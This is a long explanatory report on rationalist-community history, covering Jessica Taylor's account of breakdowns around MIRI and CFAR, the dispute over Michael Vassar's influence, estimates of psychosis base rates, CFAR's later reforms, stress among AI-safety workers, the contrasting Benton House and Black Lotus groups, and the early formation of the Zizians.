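In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around these two nonprofits, at about the same time. She knew of at least three other people in the organisations' immediate social circle who had entered psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it more briefly. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events but worked for neither organisation, went to jail after attacking a mental health worker while very paranoid. Taylor conceded that MIRI and CFAR are harder to hold responsible than Leverage, because everyone knew who belonged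 to Leverage, whereas CFAR invited different people to different events and many of the important conversations included outsiders.

### From short timelines to a breakdown

Taylor's account of the causes starts in early 2017 at an AI conference in Asilomar, California, where another attendee remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around. Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities, and a prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that this would take only five to fifteen years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR shortened their own estimates. One person noticed that his kept moving in the same direction and decided to make the whole change at once. Probability theory supports this if evidence is moving the opinion, because someone who can predict how his opinion will change should change it now, but the rule works badly when friends are adjusting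 their views to one another's.

MIRI then became very secretive about its research. It told researchers not to ask colleagues what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project would have to admit that it was secret. Instead, they were to describe their own work to an executive, who would put them in touch with people doing similar work. Taylor learned almost nothing about many of the projects around her, and a friend later told her that keeping people from talking to one another was a standard technique of abusive cults. Companies and armies also restrict what their members tell one another when they have something to protect, and MIRI's leaders believed that knowledge of how to build a powerful AI could be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

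But they were also cautious about opinions. Taylor doubted that AI was coming soon and planned a blog post estimating when it would arrive. People discouraged her, on the grounds that a serious discussion of the subject among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She heard that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even in the abstract. Someone in the community also told her that, to disagree about timelines, she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. (She notes that Yudkowsky would reject that argument himself.)

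A research institute has good reason to think hard about what it publishes, but it is much less plausible that a blog post about when AI will arrive could change humanity's fate. Anyone who believed this would have to think she had a frightening amount of power. If a few paragraphs could help end the world, perhaps a careless remark could too. Taylor asks whether it is any surprise that, after more than a year of this kind of thinking, she came to believe she could destroy everything "through subtle mental movements".

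Rationalists call information that does harm by being known or spread an "infohazard". In *Occupational Infohazards*, her follow-up of December 2021, Taylor describes those she encountered at work. Her job included thinking about AI strategy, and therefore about whether a future AI might torture astronomical numbers of people. For example, an AI whose goals were the exact negative of human values would try to build the worst possible world. MIRI's staff thought this unlikely but bad enough to plan for, and Yudkowsky had written about safeguards, such as not giving an AI a complete model of what humans value. MIRI's leaders were also working on mathematical models of extortion and binding commitments, as part of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, including when others can predict its choices. They kept some of the results secret.

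Taylor says that Nate Soares, her boss at MIRI, told her that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably already existed and somebody only had to put them together. By her account, he wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out. She compares this to a machine-learning course whose final project is to design a working AGI, with no hints allowed. Soares has since replied that he did not think it likely that the tools already existed or that either of them would come up with a workable design. While she was at MIRI, Taylor also kept noticing ways in which other people weren't up to solving alignment, until it seemed to be uniquely her job.

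She was already somewhat vulnerable. She has said that her family had a history of bipolar disorder and that she was prone to scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of being morally bad or causing harm. In the autumn of 2017, three to four months after leaving MIRI, she took a psychedelic drug, lost three nights of sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week before she went into hospital. She believed that she was intrinsically evil, that she might have started a third world war, and that she was living in a hell she had made. For days she hardly moved, for fear that moving would hurt the people around her. She was then severely depressed for months.

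Delusions usually draw on a person's surroundings, so the fact that Taylor's were about ending the world is weak evidence that her surroundings made her ill. A devout woman in the same state might have believed she was the devil, and few people would conclude that her church had made her ill. Taylor's earlier experience is better evidence. She says that in 2017, before the break, she already had most of the symptoms on a list of cult after-effects, and that for much of that time she could not talk freely about what was worrying her. But the break came months after she had left the job and immediately after a drug and three sleepless nights, which might have been enough on their own to cause it in someone with her family history.

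### Alexander's explanation

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist known for the blog Slate Star Codex, gave a different explanation in a long comment under Taylor's first post. He wrote that she had left out that she belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier and had since become one of its critics. He said Vassar and his friends regarded ordinary society as corrupt, conformist and traumatising, and thought people had to break free of it through difficult conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs. Alexander thought the combination of drugs and paranoia had caused a few full psychoses and a number of borderline ones, which the circle mostly took for progress. He believed that most or perhaps all of the people in Taylor's cluster had been involved with either Vassar's friends or the Zizians, and that MIRI and CFAR were connected to the cases mainly because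 Vassar met people through them.

Alexander admitted that he did not have hard evidence for all of this. He also said that Vassar had been kind to him, that many people worked with Vassar without becoming ill, and that he did not believe Vassar did any harm on purpose. After the two men talked, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people in it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started ideas that others passed on, but Vassar denied this.

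Taylor's post had more than 200 points before Alexander's comment appeared. By the time she wrote her follow-up, the post had fallen to 61 and the comment had 382. Yudkowsky and others said her post was misleading because it left out Vassar. He had a point, because readers trying to understand why several people broke down need to know about an influence that several of them shared. But most voters could not have known whether Alexander's facts were right, and his version was much more comfortable for anyone who worked at MIRI, donated to it or lived among its staff.

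### Taylor's answer, and Vassar's defenders

Taylor replied to the comment point by point. She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly because of a friend who taught at CFAR events, though not on its staff, and who told her that CFAR could not legally recommend a certain drug, "but...". Nor had Vassar made her suspicious. She had already sensed that people around her were acting harmfully, and it was a relief to discuss it with him. In any case, she thought MIRI's own leaders held the darker view of other people, since they had told her that researchers at the AI company DeepMind would not stop dangerous work even if they heard good reasons to. (Soares says he meant that persuading them might take too long.)

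Taylor also denied that Vassar welcomed breakdowns. A friend of his produced a text message from October 2017 in which Vassar asked for details of Taylor's breakdown and added, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." In response to the charge that his circle kept people away from psychiatrists, she says that her friends tried for a week to care for her at home and then decided, in communication with Vassar, that she needed a psychiatric institution. In her own narrative, however, somebody called her parents, who came the next day and took her to hospital without anyone asking what she wanted. She also reports that Vassar suggested a medicine for her sleeplessness, in a conversation of less than an hour, and that it made the psychosis worse. She calls the suggestion a reasonable guess but says he might have thought it through more carefully.

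Other people who had been psychotic came forward, and none of them named Vassar as the main cause. One blamed "very casual drug use that even Michael chided me for". The friend with the text message had an episode in February 2017 and said that Vassar had nothing to do with it; Vassar had occasionally recommended cannabis and psilocybin to him, but he had always refused. A third, who had filled a notebook with statements that Vassar was God and that Vassar was the devil, had spoken with him very little and described him as one medium-sized part of a larger story. Taylor had also heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without significant contact with Vassar or the Zizians. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her illness than Vassar, but she thought it made little sense to divide the blame among individuals.

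This testimony weakens Alexander's claim but does not refute it. People often cannot tell what made them ill, and someone who still admires a friend is not the best judge of that friend's influence. The friend who defended Vassar disagreed with Alexander about whether joining the circle had harmed him at all.

Taylor objected that some commenters were being inconsistent. Many had found it absurd that people at Leverage thought they could pass harmful mental objects to one another and isolated colleagues on that basis. Some of the same readers now thought that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, or even by talking to somebody who talked to them, and wanted to keep him away from vulnerable people. She argued that if such influence is possible, Leverage was studying something real, and if it isn't, the accusation against Vassar is a witch hunt. Alexander agreed that this was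 "very awkward". He replied that anyone who uses the word "cult" has already admitted that conversation can sometimes overcome a person's judgement, and that he would rather be somewhat inconsistent than force himself into a tidy view that was wrong. Another commenter suggested that perhaps only a very few people can harm others in this way.

Taylor and Alexander also disagreed about how to respond to strange ideas. Taylor thought Leverage had done better than MIRI in one way, because its members could talk openly about demons, while people around MIRI who raised such possibilities were told they were crazy and then struggled alone. She wrote that psychosis does not have to be a bad thing if the person has support. Alexander answered that psychosis is nearly always bad and that a psychotic person needs treatment. He seems clearly right about this, though a person who is merely frightened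 by an odd idea may well do better if they can mention it to someone.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than the vote counts suggest, since both described people who were already at risk. Alexander's minimum claim was that Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggested that they take drugs. The friend who defended Vassar thought that any link between Vassar and breakdowns came largely from selection, because Vassar had once told him that he sought out people who score high on psychoticism, a personality trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's system.

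One commenter who had talked to Vassar proposed a cause that draws on both explanations. He observed that many people in the community base their sense of being good on working to prevent an AI catastrophe. Vassar argued persuasively that the institutions doing this work were failing at it and misrepresenting themselves. A listener with other reasons to think well of himself could treat this as an interesting criticism of some charities, but one without them might conclude that he was evil, as several of the people who broke down reported believing about themselves. If this is correct, the harm required both the belief that the world was at stake and the attack on the people trying to save it. This is a guess, but it would explain why Vassar affected some people around MIRI so badly while others just found him good company.

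### What MIRI and CFAR staff disputed

Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and that he was sad she had had a bad time. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misconstrued him. She had described him as saying that "we" must make the whole future safe, for instance by having a limited AI design the nanotechnology needed to copy a human mind into a computer. He replied that this had been his best concrete idea at the time, but that he had not been very confident in it. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, and that he had urged every team working towards AGI to think about how its technology could end the danger. Taylor linked to his reply from her post and thanked him. An anxious employee could easily take Soares's belief that somebody had to save the world to mean that MIRI had to, and then that she had to do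 it herself.

Staff at CFAR disputed more of the facts, especially after a pseudonymous commenter alleged that junior employees could hardly avoid being debugged by their leaders and that psychedelic use spread from the leadership. A man who had worked there from 2016 to 2020 replied that this did not resemble his experience at all. He said he could easily avoid debugging sessions with Anna Salamon, who led the organisation for much of its history, and had a deep conversation of that kind with her about once every four months. Sometimes he acted as the debugger himself. He remembered psychedelics mainly as a subject staff were not supposed to discuss with workshop participants, and he remembered Salamon calling them destabilising. To his knowledge, nobody on CFAR's staff had ever had a psychotic episode.

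Salamon was harder on CFAR than her colleagues were. She first said that Taylor's post spoke for her. When they protested, she agreed that Leverage's psychology teams of 2018 and 2019 sounded considerably worse, and guessed that a typical outsider would be at least ten times as horrified watching a member of those teams as watching an employee of MIRI or CFAR. But she told her colleagues they were underestimating how many people at CFAR had had bad experiences of debugging, and how bad some had been. In the early years a peripheral member of staff had left for a psychiatric institution. Salamon thought workplace stress was definitely involved and debugging plausibly so, along with an existing condition the person had not disclosed. She also admitted, in a comment that Taylor quotes, that she had "hoarded information to have more control of people". A leader gains nothing by exaggerating such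 behavior, so her admission is better evidence against CFAR than anything its critics alleged.

Another colleague called Leverage an order of magnitude worse, but withdrew the phrase because it sounded more rigorous than it was. He stood by "substantially worse", and estimated that superiors at Leverage had spent at least ten times as many hours debugging subordinates. He allowed a few exceptions, such as that MIRI's story about itself was more urgent than Leverage's because of its beliefs about timelines, and he thought the overall pressure around the two might have been similar. On most of these accounts, the organisation with the more alarming view of the future seems to have treated its staff better, which suggests that how people treated one another every day mattered more than how soon they expected the world to end.

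Friends of Zoe Curzi separately complained that Taylor had used the impact of Curzi's essay about Leverage to make a point about a better-known target, and had drawn attention away from Leverage just as its former members were beginning to speak. Within days Taylor's post had more than three times as many comments as Curzi's. Salamon then spoke to a couple of people who had been thinking of writing about Leverage but had got distracted.

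### Was the number of cases unusual?

In these discussions, four people, including Taylor, described their own psychotic episodes, and she had heard of two more among former MIRI employees. Whether that is a lot depends on how many people were in the circle and how often young adults become psychotic anyway. Nobody involved seems to have worked this out, and any estimate would be rough.

If the circle had 150 members and 50 in every 100,000 young adults have a first psychotic episode each year, the circle would have about one first episode every thirteen years on average, or a little over 0.2 in three years (150 × 3 × 50 ÷ 100,000). Studies commonly report annual rates from about 20 to 100 per 100,000, depending on the country, the age group and how broadly the researchers define an episode.

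The question is how many people became ill for the first time within three particular years, so the relevant rate is the incidence, the rate of new cases. Using lifetime prevalence instead gives a misleadingly reassuring answer. Roughly 3 per cent of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, which would be four or five people in a group of 150 and seems to match the number of cases. But that figure includes illness that began before people joined the circle or would not begin until they were 60.

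Drug use raises the expected number of cases. If half the members used drugs that tripled their risk, which is a generous assumption, the average risk would double, because the other half would stay at the normal rate. The table shows the effect of this doubling, starting from 50 or from the high estimate of 100. The last column gives the chance of four or more cases if each person falls ill independently of the others.

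| People in the circle | First episodes per 100,000 a year | Expected in three years | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 0.2 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 150 | 100 (high estimate) | 0.5 | 1 in 800 |
| 150 | 200 (high estimate, doubled for drugs) | 0.9 | 1 in 75 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000 | 200 (high estimate, doubled for drugs) | 6 | 85 in 100 |

These rates already account for the members' youth, so raising them for age would count it twice. Sleep loss can help bring on an episode, but it is also an early symptom, and many of the cases counted in the population rate began with sleepless nights too. It would raise the expected number of cases only if people in this circle slept worse than other young adults.

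The size of the circle matters most. A thousand is not an absurd figure, because CFAR ran about sixty retreats between 2012 and 2020. If each had 25 participants, that makes 1,500 places, although many people came more than once. At least one of Taylor's cases is in the circle only because he attended CFAR events. But if the circle includes a thousand people, the count has to include every episode among them, and Taylor knew only about the ones near her.

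The number of cases is also uncertain. Some of the six may have had earlier episodes, and one of them mentioned a history of psychiatric problems. One of the two former employees may have fallen ill after 2019. People also noticed the cluster before they decided whom to count as part of the group. Among thousands of workplaces and groups of friends, a few will have, by chance, a number of cases that looks impossible to someone who examines only that group.

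Even so, under most assumptions a close circle of 150 should have had one case or none, so chance is a poor explanation unless the circle was much larger. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the cause was MIRI's secrecy, Vassar, drugs, or the kind of person drawn to all three. A reader of Taylor's second post suggested that MIRI run an anonymous survey of its staff, which would have been far more informative than these calculations.

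### What changed at MIRI and CFAR

In 2020 MIRI announced that the secret research it had started in 2017, after its timelines shortened, had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for more promising directions. By late 2021 Soares was saying he knew of no plan with much hope of bringing about a very good future. MIRI has since turned to the public, and in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is much more open than discouraging a blog post about timelines, but it would be wrong to credit Taylor's posts with the change.

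The lessons are easier to see at CFAR, which went quiet for about five years and announced its return in September 2025 with *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. It now wants to be called "A Center for Applied Rationality", so that people don't take it for the definitive one, and its instructors all work very part-time. The announcement advises anyone with a history of mania, hypomania (a milder form) or psychosis not to come, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first. It says there is some evidence that meditation retreats, philosophy books and CFAR workshops can all trigger episodes in people with that tendency. It also asks participants not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

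The organisers also raise a problem they have not solved. People at workshops discover new ways of using their minds, but have few chances to test whether these work. At Burning Man, by contrast, somebody experimenting with their identity may also have to repair an electronic sculpture after a windstorm, and can see whether it lights up. Leverage's debugging teams also lacked this kind of check.

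A former employee who had spent three years at CFAR wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He thought the old workshops had caused no problem for more than 95 per cent of participants, but that some staff had sometimes put their own agendas ahead of a participant's interests. He did not trust assurances that they had reformed. He declined to give details when asked, and another reader objected that a warning without particulars gives CFAR nothing specific to answer. That is true, but people who still share friends tend to warn one another without giving particulars.

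In November 2025, CFAR held its first main workshop since 2022 and reported that it "went quite well". Another followed near Austin in January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced a third in the San Francisco Bay Area, from 30 September to 4 October. In *What's going on at CFAR*, Salamon also asked readers whether the organisation had helped or harmed them.

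### Strain among people who work on AI risk

Far more people work on AI risk now than in 2017, and many of them expect very powerful AI within a few years. If the belief alone were enough to make people ill, there should be signs of it. The best recent evidence comes from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, an entrepreneur with an interest in psychology, described in an interview recorded in June for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation linked to effective altruism (Rodriguez, 2026). His team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most were between 25 and 45.

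Very few respondents appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. But most found the work psychologically difficult, and the median respondent reported six problems. The most common was trouble switching off after work, at 68 per cent, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of being secretly not good enough) at 60, burnout at 59, guilt at 56 and anxiety at 54. Fear of death was much less common, at 22 per cent. Forty-five per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

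Therapists who treat such people described to Rodriguez a pattern similar to the one Taylor reports, but milder. People may first feel a high from having learned something important that few others know. Some then enter a constant low-grade state of emergency, in which they check the news compulsively and feel that they can't stop working. Greenberg adds that weighing the evidence for and against a worry, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, is little use here. The exercise can show someone that she has no grounds for fearing that a friend dislikes her, but people who work on AI risk have usually examined the evidence already and still think the danger is real.

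The survey had no comparison group, and people who are struggling may have been more likely to answer. A sceptical reader compared its results with research on young academics, including a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in which 51 per cent had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns. He suspected that long hours, competition and insecure jobs explain much of the distress in AI safety, and that people there find it flattering to blame the fate of the world instead. Another reader objected that AI safety is well funded, so similar rates of distress must have another source. The sceptic replied that the money often comes as fellowships lasting a few months, after which people have to reapply.

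His explanation has some support from a smaller survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked on AI safety or hoped to. About seven in ten had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing the career. Among the things holding them back, respondents rated a shortage of well-paid jobs nearby highest.

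## Black Lotus and Benton House: two close-knit groups with opposite outcomes

In the summer of 2009, about fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, known as Benton House, to work on preventing human extinction. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had invited them, and it kept the house running afterwards for its visiting fellows. One of the first residents, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community, according to Brennan, and had learned a trade by the time he left the house. At least one member of Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp that drew on the same community some years later, also learned there what he was capable of. But former members describe lasting damage, and several people have accused the camp's leader, Brent Dill, of abuse.

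### Benton House

Blume was unemployed, having just left a doctorate in particle physics. In the spring of 2010 he explained why to a housemate, Kaj Sotala, who blogged as xuenay and published the interview in *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Yudkowsky's essays had pushed him to admit that he no longer believed in Christianity. He began posting on LessWrong and went to a meetup in Santa Barbara, and the next day Anna Salamon, who later led CFAR, talked with him about extinction. She argued that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. He went to the physics office and asked for a leave of absence.

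The arithmetic is correct, since nearly seven billion people were alive and a thousandth of that is nearly seven million. But the result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody could measure. At one in a billion the answer is seven people, a much weaker reason for a physics student to leave his degree. Blume also took the danger partly on trust. He told Sotala that "folks smarter than me" seemed to put the chance of extinction at something like 60 per cent. So he held a strong version of the belief that the world was at stake, and he tended to defer to cleverer friends, a habit that Brennan thinks makes rationalists easy to exploit.

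Most of what he did about it was mundane. He helped with an economics paper, noticed that other people wrote papers much faster, and moved on to the house's computers, where he set up a network that fellows elsewhere could connect to. Only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so Blume got his licence at 24 to help with the shopping. By the time of the interview he was an intern at a start-up that two people ran from the sunroom. It collected good and bad press reviews of popular science books, and he was spending the day finding out which pages slowed the server down. He hoped to get a steady programming job and use the salary to feed and house two or three full-time interns.

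Brennan's interviewees from Benton House and groups like it have similar memories of writing forum posts, helping somebody immigrate, and playing calibration games, which test whether people are right as often as they expect to be. One interviewee once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok. The fellows could work on whatever they liked, which some, including Sotala, found hard to get used to. The house had recently started using points to suggest which projects were most valuable, but each person still chose their own.

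Benton House was still a high-demand group, and Brennan classes it as one. Residents worked, ate and socialised with the people they lived with. In the 2017 forum post *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe*, which proposes a rationalist apartment building, Alicorn recalls about twenty people, bunk beds, and cars that anyone could more or less borrow at will. Blume told Brennan he would wake up tired and remind himself that "the lightcone" (rationalist slang for the whole future of the observable universe) depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. His mood and productivity improved a great deal, but he thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

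One man's happy memories cannot show how all twenty residents fared, and residents who were miserable there have less reason to reminisce with a journalist. Brennan doesn't idealise the period either. Several interviewees mentioned an early rationalist who had never been in a cult but who, they said, had taken far too much nitrous oxide. Even so, nobody seems to have accused Benton House of anything resembling what happened at Leverage, and one such house is enough to refute the idea that believing the world is at stake always ruins a group.

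### Black Lotus

According to CFAR, Dill joined the discussions on LessWrong in 2012 and two years later moved in with other rationalists in Berkeley, where he helped organise a solstice celebration as well as the camp. Black Lotus used several shared frameworks. The best known came from *Mage: the Ascension*, a tabletop role-playing game of the 1990s in which reality is whatever most people believe it to be, and the few who realise this can change it by force of will. The game gave members a mythology for agency, which rationalists consider a virtue. They treated social norms roughly like reality in the game, as something they could see through and disregard in order to take real control of their lives.

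The group's framework came from a rulebook about imaginary wizards, which had no guidance on settling a quarrel between friends. Somebody had to interpret it, and members supposed that Dill understood it best. Brennan thinks this gave him a great deal of control over them, which he was unable to use wisely.

He also taught that people were bad and selfish, and constantly deceived themselves and others about it. He said men did nearly everything to get sex, and women to get resources for their children. When somebody outside the camp made a choice, he would pick it apart until he found a selfish motive. When an outsider was popular or respected, he would describe ways that person exploited the weak, some of which he made up, according to Brennan.

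Nothing an outsider did could count against this theory. If a friend offered a member a ride to the airport, the theory held that she either wanted something in return or was hiding what she wanted. Brennan says the teaching became a self-fulfilling prophecy, presumably because friends drift away from people who expect everyone to use them. One former member considered the teaching the worst harm Black Lotus did, worse than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to trust people again.

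When a follower complained about Dill's behaviour, he asked several others to talk to her about it. If, say, three told him that he was in the wrong and a fourth took his side, he sent the fourth. The complainer heard one apparently independent opinion against her and never learned that most of the people he had consulted agreed with her. Everyone involved could be sincere, including the messenger.

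Dill's most demanding argument was about his depression. He persuaded some followers that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed. Several of Brennan's interviewees blamed the argument's appeal on consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. If a cured Dill would do enormous good, no amount of time, money or emotional effort spent on curing him could be too much. Brennan adds that some of what he wanted was sexual.

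This is the same calculation that brought Blume to Santa Clara. A follower who thought Dill had one chance in a thousand of someday saving a million lives would calculate an expected thousand lives saved, and her own exhaustion would look trivial beside that. But Blume was free to decide what would help, and when he turned out to be slow at writing papers, he tried something else. Dill's followers could only help Dill, who was the main source for the estimate of his own genius and who received the benefits. If he stayed depressed, that was a reason for them to try harder.

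AI had little to do with Black Lotus, and Brennan does not count the camp among the groups whose members felt like heroes of history. Black Lotus is therefore evidence that a group can go wrong in this way without believing in a coming catastrophe. The evidence is imperfect, because the camp's members lived among people who did believe in one and who were used to multiplying small chances by enormous benefits.

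Some members valued the camp. One of them did not dispute the abuse but was anxious for Brennan to report this as well. He had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill told him he was smart enough to run construction for the camp. Soon he was working sixteen-hour days in charge of a dozen people, and doing it well. He had never felt that kind of competence before. His story is similar to Blume's.

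### The allegations, and what CFAR did

Dill had attended two CFAR workshops and had volunteered or worked at three more events. He told several staff members that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which most of them understood as an unwelcome offer of help. In its 2019 account, CFAR says that many of its staff sometimes found him manipulative, and that they kept him away from some events but had no consistent policy. None of them looked up his old writings online, where they might have learned that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

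In 2017 CFAR let Dill help at a summer programme for high-school students. He invited one of them, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and he persuaded a staff member, who asked the camp director to allow it. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but kept inviting him to other events, which it now calls a mistake.

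In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to hear disputes. Its three members were volunteers, one of them on CFAR's staff. In April the panel advised against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect the complainant's privacy. The rest of the report repeated Dill's usual account of himself almost word for word, and CFAR has since said it read largely like a "pro-Brent press release". CFAR's leaders did not ask why a report on a complaint against him was so flattering.

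Three posts about Dill appeared on Medium that September. The panel responded with an email that named the complainant and wrongly claimed it had known everything in the posts when it made its decision. CFAR apologised, closed the panel down and banned Dill provisionally, which it said was not a judgement on the allegations. In November CFAR made the ban permanent and said it believed he had committed "both sexual abuse and widespread manipulation". The 2019 account calls the allegations credible and says CFAR believes he physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. CFAR knew of no serious harm that came directly from his part in its events, but many people said they had met him at one or had trusted him more because he was there.

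No court has convicted Dill of any of this. By late 2019, according to the LessWrong moderator Vaniver (2019), several other groups had looked into him and mostly decided to exclude him, but none had published its findings, chiefly for fear of being sued. Dill had withdrawn from the community and, as far as Vaniver knew, had not publicly claimed either guilt or innocence. In May 2026 his associate Defender insisted in *Brent Dill* that nearly all the claims against him are false and that nobody who knows the full story will stand behind it in public. The post does not give Dill's version of events to compare with CFAR's.

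LessWrong banned him in December 2019, and users argued over its reasons. In *ialdabaoth is banned* (the title is Dill's username), Vaniver wrote that the ban was for Dill's manipulative way of reasoning and was not a ruling on the abuse allegations. One commenter doubted this and asked whether the moderators would have banned an equally manipulative man whom nobody had accused of sex crimes. A member of the moderation team replied that they probably wouldn't have. Others pointed out that Vaniver gave hardly any examples of the manipulation, although one of Dill's essays had 141 points and two nominations for the forum's annual review.

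Vaniver was most worried about what he called a "fringe master", somebody who sets up at the edge of an established community and attracts its newcomers without submitting to its oversight. This fits what CFAR heard from people who had trusted Dill because they saw him at its events. Vaniver wanted the community to act against such people before they had clear victims. The same commenter replied that leaders with that power could use it on anyone who criticised MIRI or CFAR, and that it was the victims' public stories that had worked against Dill. The chronology supports the second point, since CFAR had the central allegations for eight months and cleared Dill through a private procedure, then acted within days once the allegations were public.

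### What differed

A former member told Brennan that Black Lotus was fine whenever Dill was away, and he still cherishes some of what happened there. Benton House had persuasive people too. Salamon recruited Blume, and Michael Vassar, who is central to the dispute over the breakdowns around MIRI, compared the house to a university. But Yudkowsky, the obvious candidate for a guru, stayed uninvolved. Blume remembers Salamon as somebody who helped him get organised, and he mentions nobody whose interpretation of other people the residents had to accept.

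The two groups also talked about different things. Blume liked that Benton House had interesting conversations at all hours, but the danger its residents worried about lay outside the house, and none of them had caused it. At Black Lotus, the danger was other people's motives. People can discuss that subject night after night, and it gives everyone present a reason to watch the others.

Benton House supports Brennan's view that outside goals keep a group healthy, since it is easy to check whether a server responds quickly. Black Lotus fits this view only in part, because it also had an outside goal. Its members had to put up a camp in the desert, and they succeeded, though Dill's teaching about human nature persisted. Brennan even lists building a giant dome at Burning Man among the activities typical of functional groups. But a dome that stays up in a windstorm is no evidence about whether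 women choose their friends for the sake of their children. An outside goal seems to protect a group only from mistakes that would make it miss the goal.

Leaving Benton House was easy. Blume had taken leave from his doctorate on good terms, and a driving licence and a year of programming were useful anywhere. The arrangement was also temporary. By January 2011 the fellowship had left Santa Clara, and a would-be visitor was asking on the forum *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* Black Lotus's teachings made leaving harder. A follower who gave up on Dill would be abandoning a man who might do more good than she ever could, and if she believed his theory, the people she would be leaving for were no better than he was.

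## The Zizians: ideas and formation

Anna Salamon, whose argument about extinction had led Mike Blume out of physics, also gave career advice to Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who writes as Ziz. LaSota was planning to become a computer engineer when, in 2012, she began reading about AI risk and donating to MIRI. She asked Salamon whether she should retrain as a researcher or earn money to give away. By LaSota's account in *Net Negative*, a post on her blog, Salamon suggested going to graduate school, finding a co-founder, dropping out and making her money from a start-up. LaSota got a master's degree but found no co-founder. At a CFAR workshop, Salamon told her she might be strategically important, and in 2015 LaSota applied to start-ups for a job that would take her to the Bay Area.

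Outsiders call the people who later gathered around LaSota the Zizians, a name she rejects. She also denies that there is a cult. Others close to the circle dislike the name because it implies that everything revolved around her. One commenter in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong discussion from early 2025, passed on the view that they were a loose set of people who read each other's blogs and argued on the same chat servers, with nobody in charge. The Independent left open whether LaSota was a manipulative cult leader or one figure in a loose network of defectors from rationalism.

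Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a Zizian. Some people have called themselves Zizians because they liked the blog. A commenter in the same thread thought one of them knew nothing about the small, coordinated group that allegedly planned violent crimes.

### The fear of being "net negative"

In 2016 LaSota attended CFAR's Workshop on AI Safety Strategy with an idea for an app for hiring actors and film crews. Paying actors to have sex on film was legal, though paying for sex was not, so the app could in effect legalise prostitution and take a cut. She had been looking for useful things that other altruists wouldn't do, and she was willing to go to prison. She dropped the idea after someone at the workshop, whom she calls Person A, told her that AI safety would lose the legitimacy it needed if people associated it with anything disreputable.

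The episode bothered LaSota because she had meant well but nearly done damage. A lecturer had also said that most people who entered the field would probably be "net negative", meaning they would do more harm than good. She thought this was a strange belief for people trying to bring in lots of newcomers. She asked Person A whether they expected her to be net negative, and Person A said yes.

LaSota slept for most of the rest of the day, then offered to leave AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist community for good if two-thirds of a few qualified judges agreed that she would do harm. She would move somewhere like Seattle and live as an ordinary person under a new name. She asked only that the judges spend at least one full day evaluating her. Person A proposed that they talk first, and they talked on and off for the rest of the week. LaSota writes that Person A suggested psychedelic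 drugs might make her less harmful, and asked questions about her sexuality that she found very uncomfortable. She says she answered because she was weighing her privacy against the fate of the world. This account comes from her recollections, which she calls "old frayed" memories.

LaSota applied Blume's calculation to harm, and feared that even a tiny chance of spoiling someone else's plan could cost millions of lives. Nobody could measure that chance, so the judgement depended on whether respected people thought she was the right sort of person, and she had no way to prove them wrong. Taylor, who knew LaSota, argues in *Occupational Infohazards* that this kind of talk also taught LaSota secrecy, because someone who might ruin the future by spreading the wrong idea would have reason to treat many ideas as infohazards.

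### Boats and a blog

LaSota's blog, Sinceriously, began with advice on motivation and habits and gradually became the place where she set out her theories of ethics and the mind. She also started Rationalist Fleet, a project to house people on boats so that they could escape Bay Area rents and spend their time studying, but it went badly. The main outside account of these years is *The Zizians*, a hostile guide that the pseudonymous writer Mojave put online to warn people off. It describes increasingly bitter blog posts, the latest of which accused MIRI and CFAR of serious crimes.

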